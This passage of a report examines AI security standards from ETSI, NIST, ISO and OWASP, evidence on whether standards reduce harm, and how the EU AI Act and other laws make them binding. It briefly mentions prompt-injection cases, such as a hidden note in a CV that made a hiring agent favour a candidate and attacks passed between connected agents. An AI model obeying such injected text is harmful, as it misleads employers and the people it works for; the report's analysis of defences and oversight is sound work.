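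There is a good case for independent testers, because most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had looked nearly perfect in their designers' own tests. Requiring them would be expensive for small companies, though, and there may not be enough skilled testers. The standard does require operators to test a system before deployment with the developer's support, but they don't have to include the people who will use it in those tests.

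Operators must also log what users do, so the furniture maker should already have a record of every approval. It could add a few simulated invoices and count how many the clerk refuses. The standard recommends analysing the logs for changes in the AI model's behaviour, but doesn't recommend the same for the people supervising it.

ETSI has a separate guide to assessing conformance, TS 104 216. Such a guide can suggest better checks, but it can't make a standard's "should" provisions mandatory.

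### How NIST, ISO and OWASP handle the same problems

*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) applies NIST's general cybersecurity framework to AI. It gives each of the framework's 106 desired outcomes separate priorities, from 1 to 3, for securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. NIST is also preparing control overlays, which select measures from its catalogue of security controls and adapt them to particular kinds of AI.

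ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for managing AI throughout an organisation, and companies can be certified against it. OWASP's Enterprise Adoption Maturity Model, published in June 2026, helps a company judge whether its management of AI agents is adequate for the agents it uses. *OWASP Introduces Agentic AI Security Maturity Framework* (Poireault, 2026) describes the model's four levels, from Level 0 (no awareness of the risks) to Level 3 (continuous oversight).

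| | NIST Cyber AI Profile | NIST control overlays | ISO/IEC 42001 | OWASP maturity model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Preliminary draft; NIST is reviewing comments | Concept paper and one outline | Published, with certification | Published guidance |
| Training | Top priority for general staff | Part of the general controls that the outline assumes | Staff must be competent and aware of the AI policy | Absent from the level descriptions |
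| Oversight | Needed for legal compliance; companies measure how often people override defensive AI | Overlays for agents planned | Covered in guidance on responsible use | People must approve high-impact decisions from Level 2 |
| Responsibility | A person is responsible for an AI system's actions | Separate overlay planned for developers | Company assigns roles and divides duties with suppliers and customers | Named owner from Level 2 |
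| Disclosure | Underlying framework includes a process for handling reports of flaws | General controls include a public reporting channel | Channels for reporting concerns and harmful effects | Absent from the level descriptions |
| Whole-system testing | Underlying framework includes learning from security tests and exercises | General controls include independent assessment | Company sets its own measures for checking the system | Occasional red teaming at Level 1, real-time monitoring at Level 3 |

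None of these entries sets a minimum for how many attacks people must catch. The profile comes closest, because it suggests that companies measure how often people override the AI used for cyber defence. Like the approval rates for Claude Code, an override rate is useful only if the company also knows how many of the AI's decisions were wrong.

The profile's priorities also fit the evidence poorly in places. For securing AI systems, it gives general staff training priority 1, training for specialists priority 2, and deciding who is accountable for an autonomous system's actions priority 3. Megas and colleagues point out that priority 3 items still matter, and they call setting the priorities "a subjective exercise", based on expert judgement and field experience. But a company with little money would reasonably start with the priority 1 items, so it might pay for an awareness course before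 deciding who is accountable for what its AI agents do.

NIST consulted a group of more than 6,500 people on the profile, according to SiliconANGLE (2025), which also reported mixed reactions to the draft. One critic complained that the draft had no guidance for systems in which one AI directs another. This omission seems serious, because the attack in Peters-Gill and colleagues' experiment with three connected agents succeeded when one agent passed text to the next.

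Progress since then has been slow. NIST planned to release a fuller public draft in 2026. NIST (2026) proposed changes for an online working session in April, and two more sessions followed in May. In mid-November, NIST's project page, now named *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments" and showed no newer draft.

The overlays are further behind. NIST had hoped to publish the first draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. At the start of December 2026, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* listed plans for five overlays, two of them for agents. Only the overlay for predictive AI, such as a model that forecasts demand or detects fraud, had even an outline. In that outline, NIST (2026) assumes that an organisation already has the "moderate" set of general controls in place, though it invites other suggestions.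 That set contains nearly 300 controls and extensions designed for federal agencies, so the furniture maker would have a lot to do before the overlay became relevant.

ISO/IEC 27090, which was still a draft in 2025, covers threats to AI systems such as poisoning and evasion. It is guidance, so companies can't be certified against it. Under ISO/IEC 42001, an auditor can certify that a company manages AI in an orderly way, but the company sets many of its own goals and can leave out listed controls if it justifies doing so. A certificate is therefore weak evidence that a particular agent can resist an attack such as a malicious invoice.

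OWASP's model is the most practical of these for a company with an agent already in use. The company places the agent in one of six categories, ranging from tools that staff use without permission to agents the company has built itself. It then compares that category with its level of governance. If the governance is too weak, the company can add controls or reduce what the agent may do. The evidence is stronger for reducing what the agent may do, because an agent that cannot pay new accounts cannot be used for that fraud, even when the clerk is tired.

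Level 2 is the weak point, because a company can reach it partly by requiring human approval for high-impact decisions. The furniture maker could meet that condition with a clerk who approves nearly everything. OWASP's volunteers know about the problem, and their *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, published in December 2025, includes attacks that exploit people's trust in an agent. The level descriptions would be more useful if they required evidence that reviewers catch such attacks.

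### A study that found 136 concerns

Vague wording can also be a problem in itself. For *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025), five researchers read three documents line by line, looking for advice that could weaken security if an organisation followed it as written. The documents were NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a toolkit from the UK's data protection regulator (the ICO), and ALTAI, a European checklist for trustworthy AI. The researchers recorded 136 concerns and reported that NIST's framework left 69% of identified risks unaddressed.

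That percentage is easy to misread. The researchers rated how likely each problem was, from 1 to 5, and how severe, from 1 to 4. They combined the two ratings to class each concern as low, medium, high or extremely high. As they define it, the "compliance-security gap" is:

gap = concerns rated high or extremely high ÷ all concerns

Every item in the calculation is a fault the researchers found in NIST's text, so the gap shows only what share of those faults they considered serious. The calculation leaves out advice that works well. It also does not measure how many risks to AI systems NIST covered, because the researchers did not check the text against a list of those risks.

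This measure can rise when a framework improves and fall when it gets worse. The researchers found 78 concerns in NIST's framework and classed 49 as high or extremely high and 29 as medium or low. If NIST resolved the 29 medium and low concerns and changed nothing else, its gap would rise to 100%. If it instead introduced 20 more low concerns, the gap would fall to 50%.

The published percentages also disagree with the paper's own counts.

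| Framework | Concerns | Rated high or extremely high | Share from these counts | Published gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | 78 | 49 | 63% | 69%, but 56% in the discussion |
| ICO toolkit | 30 | 19 | 63% | 80% |
| ALTAI | 28 | 17 | 61% | 75% |

The three documents have almost identical counts, although the paper presents the ICO toolkit as clearly the worst. The researchers may have classified the risks with a grid in one place and a numerical score in another. One table also swaps the totals for NIST and ALTAI.

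The checks on the ratings were limited. The five researchers agreed well, but their agreement does not show that they were right about what causes breaches. Four outside experts each spent about an hour reviewing only some of the concerns, mostly the serious ones. They rejected 12, and it is unclear from the paper whether the total of 136 still includes these.

The study also doesn't show that any organisation suffered an attack because it followed one of the documents. Its examples for NIST include a data breach at the insurer Anthem in 2015 and a fatal accident with an Uber self-driving car in 2018. NIST published its framework in 2023, so neither incident can be a failure of the framework. The researchers acknowledge that none of the three documents is primarily a security standard, but they object that organisations use them as if they were.

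The individual criticisms are more reliable than the scores. NIST's framework refers to "acceptable limits" without defining them and to regular tracking without specifying a frequency, so two companies could do very different things and both claim to follow it. ETSI's standard is similarly vague in requiring companies to review their training "regularly". A drafting committee could use the 136 concerns as a list of passages to revisit, but the percentages are not a sound basis for choosing between frameworks.

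An earlier study with the same basic method has better support. In *Compliance Cautions* (2020), Rock Stevens and colleagues audited American standards for tax data, payment cards and the electricity grid, and found 148 issues. Experts who worked with the standards assessed 49 of them, confirming that 36 existed in their own organisations and judging another ten plausible elsewhere. These findings are direct evidence that an organisation can comply fully and still have security problems, but they don't show whether it would be safer without the standard.

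### What Cyber Essentials achieved

Ordinary cybersecurity is the best place to look for an effect of standards on actual harm. The UK government launched Cyber Essentials in 2014 as a basic standard for organisations of any size. Its five groups of technical controls cover firewalls, secure settings, security updates, user access and malware protection. An assessor reviews the organisation's answers to a questionnaire for the basic certificate, and also tests its devices for Cyber Essentials Plus.

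In *Basic Cyber Hygiene: Does It Work?* (2019), Jose Such and colleagues assessed how well the controls would protect small companies' networks against about 200 weaknesses that an attacker could exploit over the internet with widely available tools. The controls fully or partly dealt with nearly all of them. This is good evidence that the controls can stop common attacks. It does not show that certified companies keep the controls working all year, or that the controls would stop a more skilled attacker.

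Insurance data come closer to measuring harm. The government reports that organisations with the Cyber Essentials controls make 92% fewer cyber insurance claims. But organisations choose whether to get certified, and those that do may already have been safer. Only about 3% of businesses in the government's 2025 survey said they followed the scheme, so those that do are unlikely to be typical.

An invented example shows how much this selection effect can matter. Suppose there are 10,000 companies. Of these, 2,000 are careful and have a 1% chance of making a claim each year, and 8,000 are careless and have a 6% chance. The certificate itself prevents nothing. If 900 careful and 100 careless companies get certified:

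claims among certified companies = (900 × 0.01 + 100 × 0.06) ÷ 1,000 = 1.5%

claims among the others = (1,100 × 0.01 + 7,900 × 0.06) ÷ 9,000 ≈ 5.4%

Certified companies could make 72% fewer claims even if the certificate had no effect. For selection alone to produce the reported 92%, uncertified companies would have to be 12.5 times as likely as certified ones to claim, for reasons unrelated to certification. That seems a large difference, so the controls probably prevent some claims. The 92% figure does not measure how many, because the two groups may also differ in size, industry and type of insurance.

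Selection can also work in the other direction. Some companies get certified because they have just suffered an attack, or because they want government contracts that involve sensitive information. These companies may be more attractive targets than most. Daniel Woods and Rainer Böhme's review, *SoK: Quantifying Cyber Risk* (2021), discusses studies in which organisations with more security measures also had more incidents, probably because organisations that face more attacks buy more protection. Careful companies may also notice attacks that others miss.

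Companies that had no choice about certification would make a better comparison. The wealth manager St. James's Place required its more than 2,800 partner businesses to hold Cyber Essentials Plus, and reported about 80% fewer security incidents afterwards. This avoids the main problem with the insurance figure, which is that more careful companies may choose to get certified. But there was no control group, so other changes over the same period may explain part of the fall. If St. James's Place introduced the requirement after an unusually bad year, incidents would probably have fallen anyway.

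Cyber Essentials probably reduces harm from common attacks, but by an unknown amount. All three sources of evidence suggest a reduction, and each has a different weakness.

### Does this carry over to AI?

No study appears to have compared security incidents at organisations that follow an AI security standard with incidents at similar organisations that don't. ETSI's standard, which is about a year old, is too new for such a comparison. Companies have been able to get certified under ISO/IEC 42001 for longer, but that standard covers much more than security.

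Such a study would have to be large. Suppose 5% of companies with AI agents have a serious security incident each year, and a standard halves the rate. With the same statistical standards as in the experiment on approval screens, researchers would need:

companies per group ≈ 7.84 × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.025 × 0.975) ÷ 0.025² ≈ 900

An insurer or a government could recruit 1,800 companies, offer help with certification to a randomly chosen half, and count incidents in both groups for a year. If some companies refused the help, the study would need more companies. It would also depend on companies noticing and reporting attacks, which many would not do.

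The success of Cyber Essentials is encouraging for some parts of AI security standards but provides little evidence about others. Its controls are technical, and many of its rules are exact. For example, organisations have to install important security updates within 14 days, and an assessor can check whether a laptop has them. Limits on an agent's permissions are similar, since an auditor can test whether the software blocks the agent from paying an unlisted account.

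The five Cyber Essentials controls don't include staff training, and none of them depends on a person spotting an attack while doing other work. So the evidence from Cyber Essentials can't support the provisions on training and human oversight. The attacks also differ, because a missing update is a known weakness with a known fix, while an attacker can reword a prompt injection until it works.

### Do standards raise the weakest or distract the rest?

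Supporters of baseline standards argue that such standards help the organisations that do the least about security. In the World Economic Forum's survey, about a third of organisations had no process for assessing the security of AI tools. A short list of requirements would at least prompt them to find out which tools they use and what those tools can access. A certificate also helps customers who cannot judge security themselves, such as the insurer with the claims assistant, if the auditor has tested the supplier's checks.

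Critics reply that compliance can take the place of security. An organisation with limited money and staff may put audits first because, unlike attacks, they come with deadlines. Forced password changes show how a standard can keep companies busy with a measure that does not work. The volume of advice is also a burden. Poireault reports that John Sotiropoulos, who helps lead OWASP's work on agents, called the constant flow of new guidance a "cognitive tax" on the people who have to use it. OWASP designed its maturity model partly to reduce this burden, although the model also adds to what they have to read.

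In a well-known example, assessors certified in September 2013 that the American retailer Target met the payment card industry's standard. Two months later, thieves began stealing the details of about 40 million payment cards from its systems. Critics cite the case as proof that a certificate means little. Defenders of the standard point to Verizon, which investigates card breaches and reported for years that it had never found a breached company fully compliant at the time. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because investigators who examine a company after a breach will nearly always find some lapse, and they do not examine companies that had the same lapses but no breach.

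Both sides can be right about different companies. Almost any sensible baseline helps a firm that would otherwise have spent nothing on AI security, but a firm that would have hired a good red team loses if it spends the money on paperwork instead. The overall effect of an AI standard depends heavily on which kind of firm is more common, and nobody has measured this. The survey suggests that many firms are still at an early stage, so a baseline probably does more good than harm at present. This could change if large customers begin to accept a certificate in place of test results.

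Micah Musser and colleagues proposed doing more than writing standards. Their report, *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023), recommends that governments provide test beds, which are shared facilities for trying out attacks and defences, or enable auditors to assess the security of AI models. The report came out of a July 2022 workshop on attacks against machine learning, held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and a Stanford programme.

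The recommendation predates the wide use of agents, but it suits the provisions on human oversight particularly well. The furniture maker's software supplier is unlikely to recruit hundreds of clerks to compare two approval screens. A public test bed could run the comparison once, with simulated invoices and no connection to a real bank, and publish how many fraudulent payments people refused with each screen. ETSI's committee could then use those results to set a pass mark for provision 5.1.4-3 that auditors could check.

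## When does a standard become a legal duty?

The furniture maker has to follow ETSI's AI security standard only if a law, a customer, an insurer or a court gives it a reason to. Each of the four has already given companies a reason to follow older security standards.

### Laws, purchases, contracts and courts

A law can adopt parts of a standard. In 2018, the British government published a voluntary code with 13 guidelines for connected household products such as cameras and baby monitors, and ETSI turned it into a European Standard, EN 303 645. In April 2024, a UK law made three of the guidelines compulsory. Manufacturers may no longer ship products with a shared or easily guessed default password. They must also publish a way to report flaws and state how long the product will get security updates. A manufacturer that meets the matching provisions of the standard counts as complying with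 the law. ETSI's AI standard has a similar history. If the UK makes parts of that standard compulsory too, it will probably choose a few provisions that are easy to check, such as the disclosure policy, and leave human oversight voluntary.

Governments can also require a standard when they buy something. NIST cannot order private companies to follow its standards, but the Pentagon's contracts require suppliers that handle certain sensitive information to meet 110 security requirements that NIST wrote. Falsely claiming to meet them can be expensive. In 2025, Georgia Tech's research corporation paid $875,000 to settle allegations that a laboratory had worked without antivirus software and that the university had sent the Pentagon a false security score. The settlement did not establish liability.

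Private contracts can also make a standard binding. Shops follow the payment card industry's standard because their agreements with banks require it. Insurers ask about security before they sell a policy, and a customer that answers wrongly can lose its cover. In 2022, the insurer Travelers went to court to cancel the policy of International Control Services, an American electronics manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack. The manufacturer had stated that it used multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone), but Travelers alleged that this protected only its firewall. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy. An insurer could ask the furniture maker whether a person approves every payment. The furniture maker could truthfully answer yes, even if the clerk approves 90% of the fraudulent payments.

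A court or regulator can use a standard to decide what reasonable care means. European and British data protection law requires "appropriate" security without listing the measures. In October 2022, the UK's data protection regulator fined the construction group Interserve £4.4 million after a phishing email led to the theft of data on up to 113,000 employees. The regulator judged the company's outdated software and poor staff training partly against published standards that Interserve had no legal duty to follow.

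Following common practice does not always protect a company, though. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 American case, a tugboat owner had to pay for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few other tugs had them, but the court held that a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A company that relied on an outdated AI standard could lose for the same reason.

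### What the AI Act asks for

The EU's AI Act imposes its main security and oversight duties on "high-risk" systems. These are safety components of certain regulated products, and systems used for purposes the Act lists, such as hiring, education and credit scoring. The furniture maker's invoice agent is probably not high-risk, and neither is an office assistant like Copilot in ordinary use. Software that ranks job applicants usually is. In Li and colleagues' experiment, a hidden note in a CV made an agent favour one candidate, so hiring software is a good example of what the Act requires.

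Article 15 applies to the provider, the company that puts the software on the market. The software must be resilient against outsiders who try to change its use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures against data poisoning, tampering with ready-made model components, evasion, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model. The list omits prompt injection, but the general duty covers it because the candidate who hides the note is an outsider trying to change the output.

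Article 14 requires the provider to design the software so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes understanding its limits, staying aware of automation bias, interpreting its results, overriding them and stopping the system. Under Article 26, the employer using the software must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. None of these articles sets a minimum number of manipulated rankings that a recruiter must catch. Since people missed most attacks in several experiments, an employer could use software with every feature Article 14 requires and still interview the wrong candidate. Breaching these duties can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower limit for small companies.

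The duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment adopted in 2026, postponed them partly because the standards were late, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The rules for listed uses such as hiring will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. Those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

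### From a request to a presumption

The Act leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards. A reply from the European Commission to the EU's Ombudsman in February 2026 describes how such a standard gets its legal effect:

1. The Commission asks one or more of Europe's three standards bodies to write it. For the AI Act, it asked CEN and CENELEC in 2023 and sent a revised request in 2025.
2. Experts in a joint committee, JTC 21, write the text. Commission officials attend as observers and comment on drafts.
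3. National standards bodies consult the public and vote.
4. The Commission checks the result against the law and its own request.
5. If satisfied, it cites the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette.

Once the Commission cites a standard, authorities presume that a system meeting it also meets the parts of the law that the standard covers, which is called the presumption of conformity. A provider may use another method, but it then has to show that its method satisfies the law. The standard remains voluntary, but a small company that ignores it takes on more legal work and more risk. The European Parliament or a member state can object to a cited standard, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

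The Commission's checklist for the fourth step affects how well standards can cover the human gaps. Under it, tests should be reproducible, and requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not the company's competence or resources. This is sensible for toys or lifts, which behave much the same whoever sells them. For hiring software, a requirement that the recruiter can stop the ranking would fit the checklist more easily than a requirement that the recruiter has enough time to check it, although the second may matter more.

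By October 2026, the Commission had cited one standard for the AI Act, EN 18286 on quality management (Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026)). It had considered ISO/IEC 42001 but rejected it because that standard and the Act treat risk differently and have different aims. A company therefore cannot rely on an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for the presumption of conformity.

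### Where the cybersecurity standard stands

prEN 18282, the standard meant to support Article 15's security duty, is still a draft. National bodies began consulting on it on 7 May 2026, and comments in Germany closed on 15 July. In June, the catalogue entry for the CEN and CENELEC draft listed it as not harmonised, with publication planned for 12 January 2027. That would be less than 11 months before the duties for hiring software begin, and citation takes more time. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's standards body, already listed EN 18286 as published in July, about three months before its citation. If prEN 18282 also took about three months from publication to citation, providers would have about eight months to use it before the duties begin.

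Following EN 304 223 does not create a presumption of conformity with the AI Act either. The Commission did not request the standard for the Act, has not cited it, and did not address its request for standards to ETSI. A provider can still use EN 304 223 to plan its security or as evidence of good practice.

The draft, CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), is more specific than EN 304 223 in some respects. It defines direct and indirect prompt injection, and it has separate clauses on red teaming, on what testers should assume the attacker knows, and on criteria for passing. For each of the five kinds of attack or weakness in Article 15, it sets out measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control the problem. It covers threats related to generative AI in only about a page, without this breakdown, which seems too little for a standard that may apply to software built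 on language models. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, a provider can use another measure and justify the choice in its documentation. This should keep the standard useful for longer, but it leaves auditors with more to judge.

The draft leaves conventional cybersecurity to other standards and does not replace the rules on human oversight, which will have their own standard, prEN 18229-3. That standard was also still in development in July. This division could leave a gap. In the hiring example, one team might test whether the model resists hidden notes while another checks that the recruiter can override a ranking. Neither would have tested whether the recruiter notices when hidden notes have changed a ranking.

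### The code for general-purpose models

Article 55 of the AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect both the models and their physical infrastructure. The Commission's AI Office began enforcing the rules for these developers on 2 August 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how developers can comply. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to:

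- state which attackers their security should stop, including insiders and outsiders who do not work for a state
- protect unreleased model weights with encryption, strict access controls and a record of every place that stores them
- screen staff who could reach the weights, and guard against sabotage of training data
- have outsiders review their security, and run red-team exercises
- report a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model, such as theft of the weights, within five days.

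The code concentrates on theft and sabotage at the developer, so it does little for a recruiter or a payments clerk. It does address unclear responsibility, by requiring companies to decide who oversees, owns, monitors and independently checks each systemic risk, and to give those people enough staff, money, information and computing power. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) provides a checklist for assigning these roles. It came out in late October, almost three months after enforcement began.

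Signing the code is voluntary and does not give a presumption of conformity. According to the European Parliament's briefing, only harmonised standards can do that, and the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models when it was written. A company that refuses to sign still has the duty in Article 55 and has to show the AI Office another way of meeting it.

### What manufacturers have to report

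The Cyber Resilience Act is a separate EU law that covers most hardware and software that connects to a device or network. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report any flaw in their products that attackers are exploiting, and any severe incident that affects a product's security. They must send a warning within 24 hours of finding out and fuller details within 72 hours. They must send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available for a flaw, or within a month of the fuller details for an incident. The reports go to a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency.

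The Act's reporting duty fills part of the gap left by voluntary incident reporting, but it would probably not have covered EchoLeak, because no attacker is known to have exploited that flaw. Some purely cloud-based services also fall outside the Act. From December 2027, manufacturers will also need a coordinated disclosure policy, and their products will have to meet the Act's security requirements.

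*ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA* (Poireault, 2026) describes the draft standards that ETSI sent out for approval in August. They cover 17 kinds of product, including operating systems, browsers, password managers, firewalls and connected toys. Several call for secure default settings and a machine-readable list of the software inside the product. ETSI expected the final versions by December 2026. None of the 17 is specifically for AI models or agents, though an agent built into a browser would be part of a listed product.

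Manufacturers must meet the Act's requirements, but they can do so without following these standards. Poireault therefore slightly overstates the standards' force in writing that vendors will have to meet them. For most products on the list, though, a manufacturer that uses neither a harmonised standard nor an approved certificate must pay an outside body to assess the product. Many companies will follow the standards to avoid that cost.

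### Who is bound elsewhere?

| Place | Who has duties | What binds them | What remains voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Providers and users of high-risk systems, developers of the most capable models, makers of digital products | AI Act and Cyber Resilience Act | Harmonised standards and the general-purpose code |
| United States, federal | Government agencies and many of their suppliers | Federal security law and contracts | NIST documents, for everyone else |
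| California | Developers of the most advanced models | SB 53 | The choice of standards |
| United Kingdom | Organisations that hold personal data, makers of connected consumer products, some government suppliers | Data protection and product security law, contracts | The AI code and EN 304 223 |
| China | Companies that offer generative AI to the public | Government measures and mandatory standards | Recommended standards, at least formally |

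The United States relies most on government purchasing to make standards binding. Its defence law for 2026 required the Pentagon to develop a security framework for the AI it buys and to write it into contracts. This could affect many suppliers, but not a company that sells only to private customers.

States have added duties of their own. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of advanced models to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must explain how they protect unreleased weights and how they take national and international standards into account, but they choose which standards. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, so California could learn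 of the same theft much later than the EU. Texas's AI law does not require companies to follow NIST's framework for generative AI, but a company that finds its own violation through an internal review can use substantial compliance with the framework as part of its defence.

The UK has no general AI law comparable to the EU's. A British company using an AI agent has duties mainly when the agent handles personal data or a customer's contract requires security. British companies that sell high-risk systems in the EU must follow its AI Act, so EU standards may matter more to them than the UK's voluntary code.

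China's mandatory standards begin with "GB" and its recommended ones with "GB/T". GB/T 45654, on the security of generative AI services, is only recommended, but officials use it to judge applications in the government security assessment that companies may have to pass before offering such services to the public. The official document that preceded it set numerical pass marks, including a requirement that at least 90% of a model's answers to a sample of 1,000 test questions be acceptable. Many of the questions concern political and other forbidden content, so a high score is weak evidence of resistance to attackers. But the 90% mark is a measurable threshold, which ETSI's provisions on oversight lack.

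### Should private bodies write the details?

CEN and CENELEC are private organisations, but their standards can determine what a European law means in practice. The Commission defends this on grounds of expertise. Turning "appropriate" security into testable measures takes people who know how AI systems work, and many of them work for AI companies. Companies are also the main users of the standards, so they can tell whether a requirement is workable. A committee can revise a technical document without legislators having to amend the law.

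The last argument has not held up well so far. CEN and CENELEC missed their deadlines of April and August 2025, and the EU had to amend the law partly because of the delay. Independent experts appointed by the AI Office wrote the general-purpose code in less than a year, with about a thousand participants, and anyone can read it free. The comparison is not entirely fair, since the code applies to a handful of companies and has less legal effect, but it does show that a public body can organise technical drafting. The AI Act also lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself if the standards are missing or inadequate, but in February 2026 it had no plans to do so.

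The simplest objection is that people have to pay to read the standards. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists the draft of the cybersecurity standard from €149.80. At that price, eight of the AI Act drafts would cost about €1,200. That is small compared with the cost of compliance, but enough to deter a researcher or charity that only wants to check one clause.

The EU's Court of Justice has weakened the case for these paywalls. In *James Elliott* (2016), it ruled that harmonised standards form part of EU law. In March 2024, in a case brought by the non-profits Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, it ruled that the Commission had to disclose four harmonised standards because people must be able to read the law. The Commission accepts that this applies to standards cited in the Official Journal, but says it does not apply to drafts, which have no legal effect yet. That is a fair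 reading of the ruling, but it means that people get free access only when it is too late to influence the text.

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the AI committee. Its January 2025 count had found that companies and consultancies made up more than half of the members. The Commission replied with a survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. Both could be partly right, because some independents may be consultants with corporate clients. Outsiders cannot check, because the survey results are on a closed platform, the membership list does not show employers, and the Commission admits that it has no official statistics. Even reliable head counts would not show whether a few companies dominate, because some employers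 pay for far more committee work than others.

EU law gives consumer, environmental, trade union and small-business groups a role in setting standards. According to CEN and CENELEC (2026), they can join any working group as experts, comment on drafts and attach an opinion that all voters can see, but they are only observers in the committees. The EU pays the four main groups a total of about €4.2 million a year for work on standards for everything from toys to AI. The trade unions' confederation, which represents the recruiters and clerks who would have to oversee AI systems, receives the least, €366,000. Still, the small-business group leads the working group on risk and quality management, and the trade unions lead a task group on including more people.

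In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) asked for a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They also decided to skip the final vote on a standard if the earlier consultation went well, and to leave some comments for the next edition. These changes make it more likely that companies will have standards before the duties begin, but they also favour people who were already involved and remove one opportunity to object.

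Corporate Europe Observatory wants the committee to follow rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, and to publish its minutes and its members' employers. The Commission answered that banning conflicts of interest would exclude AI companies and their expertise. That is a good argument against a ban, but it doesn't apply to disclosure, where the Commission instead cited commercial interests and the possible effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model.

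The Ombudsman closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) reports no maladministration, because the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them and is working to involve civil society. The Ombudsman suggested that the Commission use its existing means to encourage more openness, but the Commission can decline. Publishing each expert's employer and each consultant's clients would show whether a few companies dominate, without excluding anyone.
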